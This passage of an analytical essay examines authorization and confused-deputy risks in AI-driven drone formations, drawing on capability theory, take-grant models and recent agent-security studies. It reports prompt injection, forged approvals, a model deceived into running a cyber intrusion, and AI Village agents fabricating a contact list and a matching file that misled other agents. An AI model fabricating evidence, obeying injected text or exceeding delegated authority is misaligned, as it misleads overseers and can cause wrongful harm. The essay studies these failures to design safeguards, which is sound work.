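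If D1 attacks on request only when the request includes a grant for that attack, and uses that grant instead of its own, D9 can't trigger an attack because it has no grant to send. But D1 would then need a new grant for every target, and G1 can't deliver one through jamming. The 15-minute grant that D1 holds now is more like the compiler's permission over SYSX, because any message that reaches D1 during those 15 minutes might cause D1 to use it.

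The false report still works, however, because the scout only changes G1's record of the ground ahead and doesn't try to use anybody's authority. G1 would sign a grant to attack the tractor as readily as one to attack a tank.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), showed that this gap is general. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, the attacker either can't influence its final contents or could have written those contents directly. They modelled capabilities in a small programming language and found that capabilities stopped attacks like the one at Tymshare, where the attacker chooses the item that the deputy overwrites, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it.

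In one example from Rajani and colleagues, a trusted program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker can set. The mission has the same structure, with "attack" and "hold" in place of the two numbers and the scout's report in place of the value. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities are enough if trusted programs never hold a capability for anything the attacker wants to change, but they consider that restriction too strong for almost any practical use. In the mission, no drone acting on a scout's reports could be armed under that restriction.

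### Limiting a unit to what the whole chain holds

Another approach is to limit the deputy to rights that everyone in the chain holds. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes this for AI agents in companies. The design treats whoever is acting as a "composite principal", an ordered list of everyone through whom the authority passed, with the rights that each held at the time. If K₀ is the set of rights of the first party and Kₙ that of the party about to act, the effective authority is the intersection of all the sets, leaving out expired rights:

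K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy, because the deputy's privileges can't exceed the caller's.

For D1's attack, the list is the commander, C, G1 and D1. The scout isn't on the list because it passed on information but no authority. Each grant is no wider than the one before, so the intersection is D1's own grant, which covers the attack on the tractor.

If we include the scout in the intersection because its report started the process, the rule blocks attacks based on true reports as well as false ones. The scout has rights only to fly, look and report, so the intersection contains no right to attack. Sensor-to-shooter work, in which one machine finds a target and another destroys it, depends on the finder not needing the shooter's rights. Leaving the scout out allows this work, but the intersection rule then does not account for the scout's influence.

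David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recommends a similar rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This makes sense for an assistant that reads emails from strangers. Taken literally, though, it would disarm any drone whose model reads a scout's report, and it would reduce a model that reads the markings on an enemy vehicle to the enemy's privileges.

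Tallam tested the core of the policy engine. The attenuation rule held in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. This is good evidence that software can compute the intersection correctly and quickly, but it doesn't help determine who belongs in the chain.

### A right to nominate targets

Artillery has long separated finding a target from firing at it. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a course text for officers, a forward observer locates targets and calls for fire, and a fire direction center works out the firing data for the guns. An older Marine Corps manual describes the call as a request. The observer doesn't need authority to fire the guns, but has a recognised role in requesting fire that a bystander with a radio lacks.

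Gallo similarly refines the definition of a confused deputy by counting what a requester is entitled to cause as well as what it may do directly. A customer of a payment service is entitled to cause a payment, though not to operate the bank's systems, so the service isn't a confused deputy when it moves the money. The customer at Tymshare wasn't entitled to cause any change to BILL. When the compiler wrote its statistics, it was acting on its own behalf, so the customer's rights were irrelevant.

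The commander could therefore add a second permitted action, "nominate", to the root grant. G1 would give the scout a grant to nominate targets, and D1's enforcement point would require two valid chains, one for the attack and one for the nomination. The intersection rule would then be useful, because it would compare the limits on the two rights instead of the rights themselves.

| Field | Scout may nominate | D1 may attack | D1 may attack on the scout's nomination |
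|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Armoured vehicles | Tanks | Tanks |
| East | 0–2 km | 1–3 km | 1–2 km |
| North | 0–10 km | 4–6 km | 4–6 km |
| Time window | 14:05–14:50 | 14:20–14:35 | 14:20–14:35 |
| Number | 3 nominations | 1 engagement | 1 engagement |

This stops D9, an enemy without the scout's key, and any sensor that nobody authorized to nominate targets. Surapani and colleagues describe the general idea with two graphs, one recording who passed authority to whom and the other recording where information came from. Software should evaluate both at the moment of action, because the first shows what authority is available and the second shows whether the information behind the action came from a source allowed to invoke that authority.

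The tractor is still in danger because it stands 1.6 km east, inside the overlap. The scout has the right to nominate targets, but its nomination can still be wrong, so something has to check the nomination itself.

Rajani and colleagues' theory allows for such a check. In their strictest design, every value carries a label for the least trusted party that could have influenced it, and the system prevents low-labeled values from changing anything protected. This prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, but it would also prevent every strike that began with a scout's report. They therefore allow a programmer to "endorse" a part of the program, declaring that it acts on an outsider's influence on purpose. In their example, a customer who submits a longer program to a compiler changes the bill, as intended. But endorsed code is exempt from the definition, so the proof doesn't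 show that the endorsement was wise. AgentCap has a similar limit, since its checks on where a payment's details came from can't make up for a wrongly trusted source.

In the mission, the endorsement is the check on the scout's nomination, so it matters whether the endorsement is independent of the scout. The easiest check is for D1 to look at the target itself, but if D1 runs the same recognition software as the scout, it may well make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Software that recognises vehicles may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation. A different kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, would probably be a better check. A human operator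 who can see only the scout's picture isn't independent either.

Two reports can also come from one observation. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Similarly, G1 might mark the scout's tank on a shared map, and another drone's model might read the mark and report a tank there too. To prevent this, each nomination could identify the original sensor reading, and the enforcement point could count two nominations from the same reading as one.

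Gallo also acknowledges a loophole, which is that a deputy could pass off an action somebody else prompted as its own. D1's grant lets it attack tanks it finds itself, with no nomination. If D1's model reads the scout's report, flies over and then describes the tractor as its own sighting, the enforcement point has no nomination to check. The safest fix seems to be requiring independent confirmation before every attack, whoever found the target. Gallo's model also covers only a single chain of requests. Gallo leaves to future work cases where several chains join, such as a strike that depends on reports from two scouts.

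### Why language models make likely deputies

All of this could happen with conventional software, as it did at Tymshare. Language models make it more likely, for two reasons.

One reason a language model can become a confused deputy is that it receives its orders and its information through the same channel. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this problem with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the text to the database separately. They can't do the same for a language model, because its orders, a scout's report and the words on a road sign all reach it as parts of one sequence, and it predicts what should come next. Developers can reduce the risk by marking outside text as information or by training the model to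 give priority to its orders. David C doubts that anything will remove the risk, and calls the models "inherently confusable". He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. That is a strong argument against letting a model control weapon release directly.

The second reason is that models tend to trust other agents. Reid and colleagues write that developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent is likely to treat another agent's request as approved. They recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models rely too much on other agents' opinions, even when those opinions contradict what the models know.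 In its diagnostic tests, models also made poor use of an agent's past record in deciding whether to trust it. In the mission, D1's model might accept the scout's report of a tank even when D1's own camera shows a tractor and the scout has already been wrong twice.

A check outside the model can contain some of this. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of four software agents that could change a store of email records. One agent reviewed each task before another carried it out. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times. In one attack, they replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe task went ahead without further protection, but none did when the system used signed approvals and a separate policy check, even though the reviewer was equally compromised.

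Safin and colleagues then tested each protection alone against an attacker who had the signing key. Signatures alone were no better than no protection, because a valid signature shows who approved an action but not whether the action is allowed. The policy check alone stopped every attack.

The other attack hid a false approval in a document that one of the agents retrieved. The reviewer approved no unsafe tasks as a result, but the false approval led it to refuse about half of the legitimate ones. An enemy might likewise be able to keep a formation from attacking by sending it messages that look forged. An extra call to the model, which removed claims of approval before the review, cut the wrongful refusals to 7.4 percent. The reviewer then approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped those.

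The study was small and used only one model. The policy listed which actions may touch which records, and the same group wrote both the policy and the tasks. An equivalent policy for D1 would permit attacks on tanks in a certain area between certain times, and it would allow the attack on the tractor.

### Delegation Without Trust, a test of confinement

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from the assumption that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model outputs. By their standard, a system is secure only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats:

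- a confused deputy
- theft and reuse of a credential
- an agent that gains more permissions than its task needs
- a compromised sub-agent with authority that is too broad

Dantuluri and Sundi first compared four widely used ways of building agents. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. With default settings, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the four threats. The protocol partially protected against stolen credentials but not the other three. They cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, which makes that finding more convincing.

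They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. It issues a narrower credential at each delegation, ties the credential to one agent, and checks every call without consulting the model. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The broker blocked their versions of all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged credentials. A stolen credential worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, which the design assumes is impossible.

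The most striking result is how much the broker reduced the damage a compromised sub-agent could do. In a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could reach all of them, but with the broker it could reach a mean of 1.5 over 2,000 random scenarios. The size of this drop depends mostly on the set-up, because 8,100 is the size of the environment and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on another useful property, which follows from the containment rule: the sub-agent's reach stays tied to its task however large the environment grows.

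Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product their paper presents as a commercial application of the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so others can't easily repeat the test. The test used no live model, so it can't show how often attempts to take over a model would succeed, or whether agents could still do useful work with such narrow credentials. The test's actions were abstract pairs of a tool and a resource, and connecting the broker to the four systems is future work.

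The broker has a more basic limit against confused deputies. It only checks whether a call fits the credential, so it can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something the credential doesn't cover. D1's grant covers a single attack on a tank. By this measure, D1's reach is about as small as it can be, but one wrong attack can still kill the farmer.

### When the false report leads to a permitted attack

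Even with every protection described so far, if the scout and D1 both mistake the tractor for a tank, D1 will attack it. The scout's nomination can be signed and within its limits, D1's grant can be valid, and D1's own software can confirm that the target is a tank. No check on authority can prevent this attack, because both machines are acting within their authority and are wrong only about what the target is.

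The grants limit the damage. An enemy who controls the scout can make three nominations, but G1 has authority for only two engagements, so the scout can cause at most two wrong attacks by G1's group, only between 0 and 2 km east and only until 14:50. A human commander could reduce the risk further by requiring an operator's approval near houses, or by suspending the scout's right to nominate after one proven mistake. However, an enemy could exploit the second measure by placing a decoy tank to get a good scout suspended.

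An enemy may have aims other than causing a wrong attack. It could use two decoys to draw both of G1's engagements, then drive real tanks through the western half. A captured scout could also leave a tank out of its reports, or report friendly troops beside the tank so that G1 calls off the attack. A nomination right does not prevent these cases, because no one exceeds a right in any of them.

Even a true report can lead to an attack that the commander would not want. The tank may be real, but its crew may be surrendering. The envelope in the example has no field for surrender, so D1's attack would still be within its grant. Several attacks that are each acceptable can also have a combined effect that nobody would have approved.

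Narrower grants reduce all of these risks, but they also rule out some attacks on real tanks. If D1 may attack only between 1 and 2 km east, it cannot attack a tank at 2.5 km, even when the scout's report is correct.

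## How a chain can do more than anyone authorized

A formation as a whole can do something no commander approved even when every grant in the chain is valid and no wider than the one above it. This is authority amplification, in which a chain or group of units brings about more than the commander meant the root grant to allow. It has at least seven forms, including the confused deputy and groups that jointly exceed a limit on engagements.

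### Five routes in the example mission

One unit may hold grants from two commanders. Suppose a neighbouring commander borrows D1 to watch a valley outside the box. If D1's enforcement point merged the two grants field by field, it would take "attack" from one and the valley from the other, and allow an attack in the valley. Requiring a single chain to cover the whole request prevents this. But suppose the neighbour instead asks D1 to jam all radio traffic on a road inside the box. D1's own commander allowed attacks on that road because an observer on a hill can call them off by radio. D1 could now attack a tank there while its own jamming cuts off the observer. Each action has a complete chain, but neither commander approved doing both at once.

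Units can also combine their permissions. Suppose the scouts are allowed to follow people on foot so that the armed drones can avoid harming them, and the armed drones are allowed to attack armoured vehicles. Together they can follow one enemy officer until he climbs into an armoured vehicle and then destroy it, even though the commander never authorized a hunt for a particular person.

Permitted steps may add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a village has three roads out, and G1, G2 and G3 each destroy a tank on a different one. The wrecks block the roads and trap the residents. The commander would have refused to cut off the village, but each attack was inside the envelope and the formation used only three of its six engagements.

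A recommendation may become an order as it passes down the chain. C sends G1 an assessment that a column of tanks would be worth attacking if the commander agrees. G1's model passes this to D1 as a task, and D1 has a valid grant for the area, so it attacks before the commander has decided. The OECD's database of AI incidents records a civilian case from May 2026, in which one chatbot's output led a trading bot to transfer tokens.

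Finally, the commanding system may be able to change the rules. Each enforcement point needs a table of which vehicles count as armoured. If C can update that table, it can add trucks, and every existing grant for armoured vehicles then covers trucks without a new signature. C could do more if it controlled the service that issues grants or the list of commanders' keys.

*The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. The phrase doesn't fit most of these examples, because the machines in them don't disobey anything.

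### Amplification by design

Designers of capability systems sometimes deliberately let a program combine two rights to gain a third, which they call rights amplification. C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification* gives the example of a sealed message and an unsealer. A program needs both to read the message, which may contain further capabilities. Programmers can use the same technique to require a quorum, so that nothing happens until enough parties have contributed.

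The commander could load every drone with a sealed grant for attacks near the village and give the unsealer to a human operator. A drone can't use the grant alone, and the operator has no weapon, but together they can attack. This is amplification too, but here the commander chose the combination, while nobody chose the one in the jamming example.

### Why no general test exists

Before launch, a commander might want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give D9, the drone with no grant, a right to attack. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked this question about computer systems in general.

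Harrison and colleagues model access rights as a table with a row for each active party, such as a running program, and a column for each thing a party can have rights over, including the other parties. Each cell lists the rights that one party has over one thing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells, and if they are, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy parties and things. A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't already have it. Since the owner of a file can always give access away, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted parties from the table before asking whether a right can leak.

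They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every set of commands and every starting table. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, out of access rights:

- Each cell of the tape is a party, and the symbol in the cell is a right that the party has over itself.
- Each party owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
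- One further right marks the machine's position and its current state.
- Each move of the machine is a command. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new party.

One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict whether this will happen for every Turing machine, so none can predict every leak.

The result means that the question is undecidable for some sets of rules, which Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, says are depressingly easy to write. Miller complains that people often misread it as meaning that nobody can ever decide the question. For other sets of rules, an algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues themselves gave one for systems in which each command makes only a single change, though they thought such systems unrealistic.

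In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result still holds. They also question the 1976 paper's definition of a leak. Under that definition, if the commander cancels D1's grant at 14:20 and renews it at 14:25, the renewal counts as a leak because D1 lacked the right just before. They think it makes more sense to compare each cell with the starting table, but they show that the question is still undecidable under this definition.

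### The take-grant model

Other researchers then looked for rules that make the question answerable. The best-known result is the take-grant model, which represents the parties as points and their rights as arrows between them. Bishop (1990), in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for changing rights:

- **Take:** if X has the "take" right over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
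- **Grant:** if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new party and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights it has over another party.

With these rules, a computer can decide, in time proportional to the size of the diagram, whether a given party could ever obtain a given right, even though the parties can create as many new parties as they like.

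The model also shows that authority can travel against the arrows. Suppose G1 can grant rights to D1 and has no other link to it, and D1 has the neighbouring commander's permission to watch the valley. G1 can obtain that permission if D1 cooperates:

1. G1 creates a software agent, V, and has the rights to take from it and grant to it.
2. G1 gives D1 the right to grant to V.
3. D1 grants its permission for the valley to V.
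4. G1 takes the permission from V.

If every party is active and cooperates, a right can therefore spread between any two parties connected by an unbroken series of take or grant links, whichever way the links point. Bishop calls a largest possible group of active parties connected in this way an "island". Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. C, the group leaders and the drones form one island. When the neighbouring commander's system gives D1 a grant, it joins its own island to theirs.

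The example mission is stricter than the model because D1's grants may prohibit further re-delegation, in which case the third step fails. The model can therefore flag transfers that the real formation would block. Such a false alarm is safer than a missed transfer, but the model covers only transfers of rights. Even if that transfer is blocked, D1 could watch the valley at G1's request and report what it saw.

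Permitted steps can also give a subordinate power over its superior. Suppose C can take rights from group leader G1, and G1 can grant rights to drone D1. C takes from G1 the right to grant to D1, then uses it to give D1 the right to take from G1. After these two steps, D1 can take every right G1 has. Bishop prevents this with modified rules that drop the take right whenever it would let a subordinate take from a superior.

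An enemy who controls one machine can't count on the others to cooperate. Bishop shows that nobody can steal a right from an unwilling holder if no party has the take right over another active party. Signed grants meet this condition because a new grant exists only if the holder signs it. A maintenance tool that let C copy G1's key would violate the condition.

### Fixed and changing command structures

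A formation with fixed membership is easier to check than one that can grow. Harrison and colleagues showed that if no command can create anything, an algorithm can always decide whether a right will leak. But for arbitrary rules the algorithm probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table, so it is practical only for small formations.

The example formation has 19 machines and can't build more in flight, but G1 can start new software agents at any time, and each one is a new party in the table. The undecidability result therefore applies to the formation if its rules are arbitrary, but under the take-grant rules the test stays fast even as it adds agents.

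The choice of rules for passing authority therefore matters more than whether agents join or leave during the mission. A commander can allow such changes if the rules are few, simple and fixed before launch. If C can rewrite the rules after launch, an analysis done before the mission no longer applies.

### How an order drifts

These analyses cover the rights passed down a chain but not the meaning of the orders. In a chain of language models, each machine rewrites the order it received for the machine below, and the meaning can change even when each machine correctly narrows the authority it passes on.

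| Step | Order in words | Limits in the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to C | Keep armoured vehicles from reaching the bridge before 15:00 | Armoured vehicles, 10 km by 10 km, 60 minutes |
| C to G1 | Destroy armoured vehicles in the western half | Armoured vehicles, 5 km by 10 km, 45 minutes |
| G1 to D1 | Destroy the nearest tank | Tanks, 2 km by 2 km, 15 minutes |

Suppose the nearest tank is driving away from the bridge. D1 destroys it, and another tank reaches the bridge because G1 has no drone left in position. The attack passes every check on authority, and each rewritten order was a reasonable way to carry out the order above it. But the first rewritten order left out the bridge, so D1 could not tell which tank mattered.

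The containment proof works because "no wider than" is transitive. The same reasoning fails for meaning, because each order can be close in meaning to the one before it while the last is far from the first. A check on meaning therefore has to compare every order with the commander's original words, so units have to pass those words down the chain with the grants.

### SentinelAgent, a test of checks on intent

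*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) presents a system that makes this comparison for software agents in US government offices. The agents can't sign grants themselves. To delegate, an agent sends a central service the permissions it wants to pass on and a description of the subtask. The service signs the grant only if the permissions are no wider than the agent's own and the subtask fits the user's original request.

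The check on intent has three stages. A filter first looks for suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". A small neural network, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, then compares the subtask with the original request. The last stage overrules a finding of contradiction if the subtask contains a routine word, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious one. Patil added this stage because the network tended to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction.

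Two further checks don't depend on wording. While an agent works, one program blocks any operation that isn't on the list for the agent's permissions. Afterwards, another program blocks any type of output that isn't on a second list. In Patil's example, an agent that may look up benefit records tries to send data outside the agency, and the first check stops it. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the second check blocks.

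Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios from 13 areas of government work, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Intent, with the network as its makers supplied it | 20 |
| Operations | 130 |
| Outputs | 20 |
| Operations and outputs | 150 |
| All three | 150 |

No combination blocked a legitimate scenario. The intent check did not increase the total number of attacks stopped, but it stopped 20 of them earlier, before the agent received a token.

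Patil then trained the network on 190 examples of government delegation, which raised the share of malicious subtasks it recognised from 1.7 to 88.3 percent. The paper also gives 88.3 percent as the result for intent checking on the 150 attacks. But 88.3 percent of 150 is 132.45, which isn't a whole number, so the figure can't be a count from that test. Patil probably carried it over from the training examples. In a separate test, the intent check caught only three of 23 skilfully reworded attacks.

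Patil also wrote eight descriptions that each have an innocent and a harmful reading. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean community support or selling data to insurers. The word filter flagged none of the eight. Patil uses them to argue that no deterministic method can check intent without errors. The examples support the broader conclusion that when the same words fit both readings, no method, deterministic or not, can tell from the words alone which one is meant.

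The perfect combined score is weak evidence, because Patil designed both the attacks and the defences, and built each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. Patil acknowledges this, and acknowledges that an attack with innocent wording, a permitted operation and a permitted type of output would succeed. The system blocked all of roughly 120 further attacks, but many of those used tricks with web addresses or capital letters that have little to do with meaning. The evidence for narrowing is better, because a program that explored 2.7 million states of the design found no violation of the six properties other than intent.

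D1's attack on the wrong tank is the kind of case that gets through. Attacking a tank is a permitted operation with an expected result, so only the check on intent, the weakest of the three, could stop it. That check would probably do worse in a military setting. A filter can look for "exfiltrate" because the word is rare in legitimate office work, but words like "destroy" are common in legitimate military orders. The override is also risky, since an order to verify that a vehicle is empty by firing at it contains the routine word "verify".

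### Checks on single actions

In an article for the Modern War Institute (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that autonomous operations consist of small actions that each look permissible, such as moving, scanning or opening something, while the harm comes from the sequence, so a control that checks one action at a time misses it. The article opens with a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers falsely presented the operation to a model as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations, from reconnaissance to collecting passwords and other credentials. Humans took part at only a few points.

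Oktenli proposes three design properties. First, the system should have an enforcement point outside the AI model. Second, it should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive in time. Third, its freedom to act alone should shrink as the stakes rise, so that a strike near protected civilian infrastructure always needs human approval.

These are sensible, but none of them tracks a sequence. In the village example, G3's drone would pause before the third attack, and an operator would receive a request to destroy one tank on one road. The request would look harmless unless the operator knew about the other two wrecks.

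A trajectory check would have to compare the likely result of an action with a list of forbidden results. Let s be the present situation, a the proposed action, and f(s, a) the situation that the action would probably produce. If F is the set of situations the commander forbids, the check allows a only when

f(s, a) ∉ F

For the village, s is the set of open roads, and F contains the situation in which none is open. The check allows the first attack, which leaves two roads open, and the second, which leaves one, but refuses the third because it would leave none.

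The formula is simple, but the check needs a lot of information. The commander must have thought of the village beforehand and written the limit in a form that software can test. The check also needs a map of the roads and a way to predict whether a wreck will block one. It needs a record of what G1 and G2 have already done, including any attack still under way, and of any roads closed by the enemy or another friendly formation. Patil found a small version of this problem in 50 tests of delegation chains running side by side. In five of them, one chain changed a record that the other relied on, and the system had to notify the second chain and check it again.

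Some of this information will be missing. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that agents can stay fully authorized and still become unsafe as their behaviour drifts. It proposes estimating an upper bound on unobserved risk. The system allows an action only if its capacity exceeds that bound by a safety margin. In the village, a cautious G3 that lost contact would assume that the other two roads were blocked and leave its own open. If all three groups lost contact and reasoned this way, none could attack on its road.

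### Limits on a group's joint effect

The commander can avoid much of this by dividing the joint limit before launch, as with engagements. If at least one road must stay open, the root grant can name the southern road and forbid any attack that would block it. Each drone can then check the limit alone, even under jamming. Enemy tanks on the southern road would be safe from attack, but the groups could attack freely on the other two.

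This works because the forbidden result needs all three roads, so protecting one is enough. A rule against hunting a particular officer is harder to divide, because the scouts have good reasons to follow people, the drones have good reasons to attack armoured vehicles, and only the purpose connecting the two is forbidden.

### Forbidden combinations of rights

A commander could also forbid any unit from holding jamming and attack rights at the same time. D1 would then have to refuse the neighbouring commander's request. But if D2 jams the road while D1 attacks, the observer is just as helpless, even though neither drone holds both rights.

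The rule therefore has to apply to every group of units that can pool rights, which in the take-grant model means every island. Since the whole formation is one island, the rule would ban it from having both jammers and weapons. A less drastic rule would restrict use instead of possession, by forbidding drones to attack on a road while any friendly unit is jamming it. But the drones would then need to know which units are jamming, which is hard to find out by radio during jamming. Allowing jamming and attacks only in separate time windows would solve that.

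Someone also has to think of each dangerous combination. Twenty kinds of rights form 190 pairs, which a staff officer could review in a day or two, but they form 1,140 groups of three.

### Separating planning from granting

C's ability to change the rules is the easiest route to close. The AI model that plans the mission should be able to propose a grant but not sign it. The separate component that counts C's engagements should sign grants instead. Changes to the table of vehicle types or the list of commanders' keys should need a human commander's signature, which C can request but not produce.

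Patil's central service separates the two roles in this way, but agents in the field would need contact with it. Each group leader could instead carry its own signing component. Patil warns that all the system's guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the service. Patil also simulated a version with three copies of the service, two of which must sign. This version kept working when one copy failed or produced bad signatures, and stopped issuing tokens when two crashed.

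Separate channels can help keep recommendations from becoming orders. Miller describes a one-way channel between two programs that accepts only whole numbers, so it can carry information but not a capability. G1 could likewise accept recommendations only as coordinates and numeric codes, and orders only as signed messages in a different format, so that a recommendation could no longer pass for an order. G1's model might still act on a recommendation without an order, so D1's enforcement point should also require the number of a signed order before each attack.

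### Analysis before the mission

*Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) shows how to compute every right each party could ever obtain under the take-grant rules. The method applies the rules until they produce nothing new. Each party needs to create only one new party, since creating more would add nothing. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of parties. The commander and the 19 machines make 20 parties, or 40 after each has created one, and 40⁴ is about 2.6 million steps, which a laptop can do almost at once. A formation of 500 machines would need about a trillion steps.

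The result may be a long list of possible leaks, so Frank and Bishop also give each step a weight and look for the route with the lowest total. If the weight reflects how many machines an enemy would have to control, the staff can deal first with the leaks that need only one. They can also use the weights to choose which links to monitor when it isn't possible to monitor them all. Finding the most probable route is also practical if the steps are independent, because taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns it into an ordinary shortest-path search. Frank and Bishop thought it would be too hard, so they decided against using probabilities as weights.

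Miller points out that analyzing permissions alone can give false reassurance, while analyzing who can influence whom is safe but too strict. Under the stricter analysis, the scout can cause any attack by G1's drones. Miller's preferred method also accounts for how some of the programs behave. If D1's enforcement point always requires confirmation from a second sensor, the scout can cause fewer attacks than the links alone would allow.

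This method depends on knowing how each program behaves. Engineers can establish this for a short enforcement program, but not for a large language model. It is therefore safest to assume that every AI model in the formation might pass on any right or message it can, and to rely only on the enforcement programs around it.

The analysis also has to cover formations that work together. Network engineers call a similar problem cascade vulnerability. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) describes how an opponent can pass data improperly across a network of individually approved computers without having to defeat any single computer strong enough to be trusted with that flow. Likewise, two commanders can each have a sound analysis of their own formation, but both analyses stop being valid when one commander borrows the other's drone. Somebody has to analyse the two formations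 as one before D1 accepts the second grant.

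## Finding out who authorized a strike

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators will ask who authorized it. That is really four questions:

- Who permitted the attack?
- Who or what chose the target?
- What information led to that choice?
- Who could have stopped the attack?

For D1's attack on the farmer's tractor, each question has a different answer. The commander permitted the attack through the grants to C, G1 and D1. G1's AI model chose the target using information from the scout. D1's enforcement point could have stopped the attack if it had required a second kind of sensor, and an operator could have stopped it if anyone had asked one. Legal blame depends on these facts but isn't determined by them alone.

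The delegation chain records only permission. It doesn't include the scout, and it would be the same if the tractor had been a tank. The permission is also general, since the commander permitted attacks on armoured vehicles in a certain area and never considered this one. Bucci and Lu write that systems that only give advice influence decisions but do not exercise authority. That distinction is sensible for access control, but it means a program that recommends targets may not appear in any grant, however much people rely on it.

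### Records and reconstruction

To answer all four questions, investigators need at least six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The signed chain, and any cancellations with their time of arrival | Who permitted the attack |
| Orders | The wording at every level, starting with the commander's own | Who or what chose the target |
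| Messages | Reports, recommendations and requests, with their senders | Who influenced the choice |
| Sensor inputs | The images and positions that the machines used, and how old they were | What information led to the choice |
| Software versions | The exact programs, AI models, settings and table of vehicle types | Whether the software worked as designed |
| Enforcement decisions | Each request, the data that the check used, and the result | Whether a check could have stopped the attack |

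The record should also include refusals. If D5's enforcement point refused three requests and then allowed a fourth, investigators will want to know what changed in between. AgentCap logs each refusal by its policy engine with the exact reason. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also designed it to create a decision and its record in the same step, so a programmer can't cause an unrecorded approval by forgetting a logging command. AgentCap then signs the record's number into the token. A drone's release command could carry the number of the decision behind it in the same way.

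With these records, an investigation could proceed as follows:

1. Establish where and when the munition hit, from evidence outside the formation such as the crater, fragments and satellite images.
2. Copy the records and software of every machine before anyone restarts or updates it.
3. Work out which drone attacked, by comparing flight tracks, messages and remaining munitions.
4. Put all the clocks on one timeline.
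5. Check the chain of grants as it stood at the moment of the attack, including any cancellation that had reached the drone by then.
6. Run the recorded inputs through the same version of the enforcement program and compare the results.
7. Follow the order back, message by message, to the sensor readings behind it.
8. List every person and machine that could have stopped the attack, and what each of them knew in time.

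Investigators can use the messages to estimate how far apart the clocks are, because no message can arrive before it is sent. Suppose G2 logged sending an order at 14:32:10, and D5 logged receiving it at 14:32:07. D5's clock must be at least 3 seconds behind G2's. If D5 replied at 14:32:09 by its own clock and the reply reached G2 at 14:32:14 by G2's clock, D5's clock is at most 5 seconds behind. The time of D5's attack on G2's clock is therefore known only to within a two-second window. If a cancellation reached G2 in that window, nobody may ever know whether D5 attacked before or after it.

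Rerunning the enforcement program is fairly conclusive, because a short conventional program should give the same answer to the same input. A language model may give different answers, so investigators can save the model and its full input and run it a hundred times to estimate how often it picks the same target, but this doesn't explain why it picked that target during the mission. Asking the model to explain its choice is weaker still, since it generates the explanation afterwards, and that explanation may have little to do with what caused the original choice.

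### A strike 400 metres outside the box

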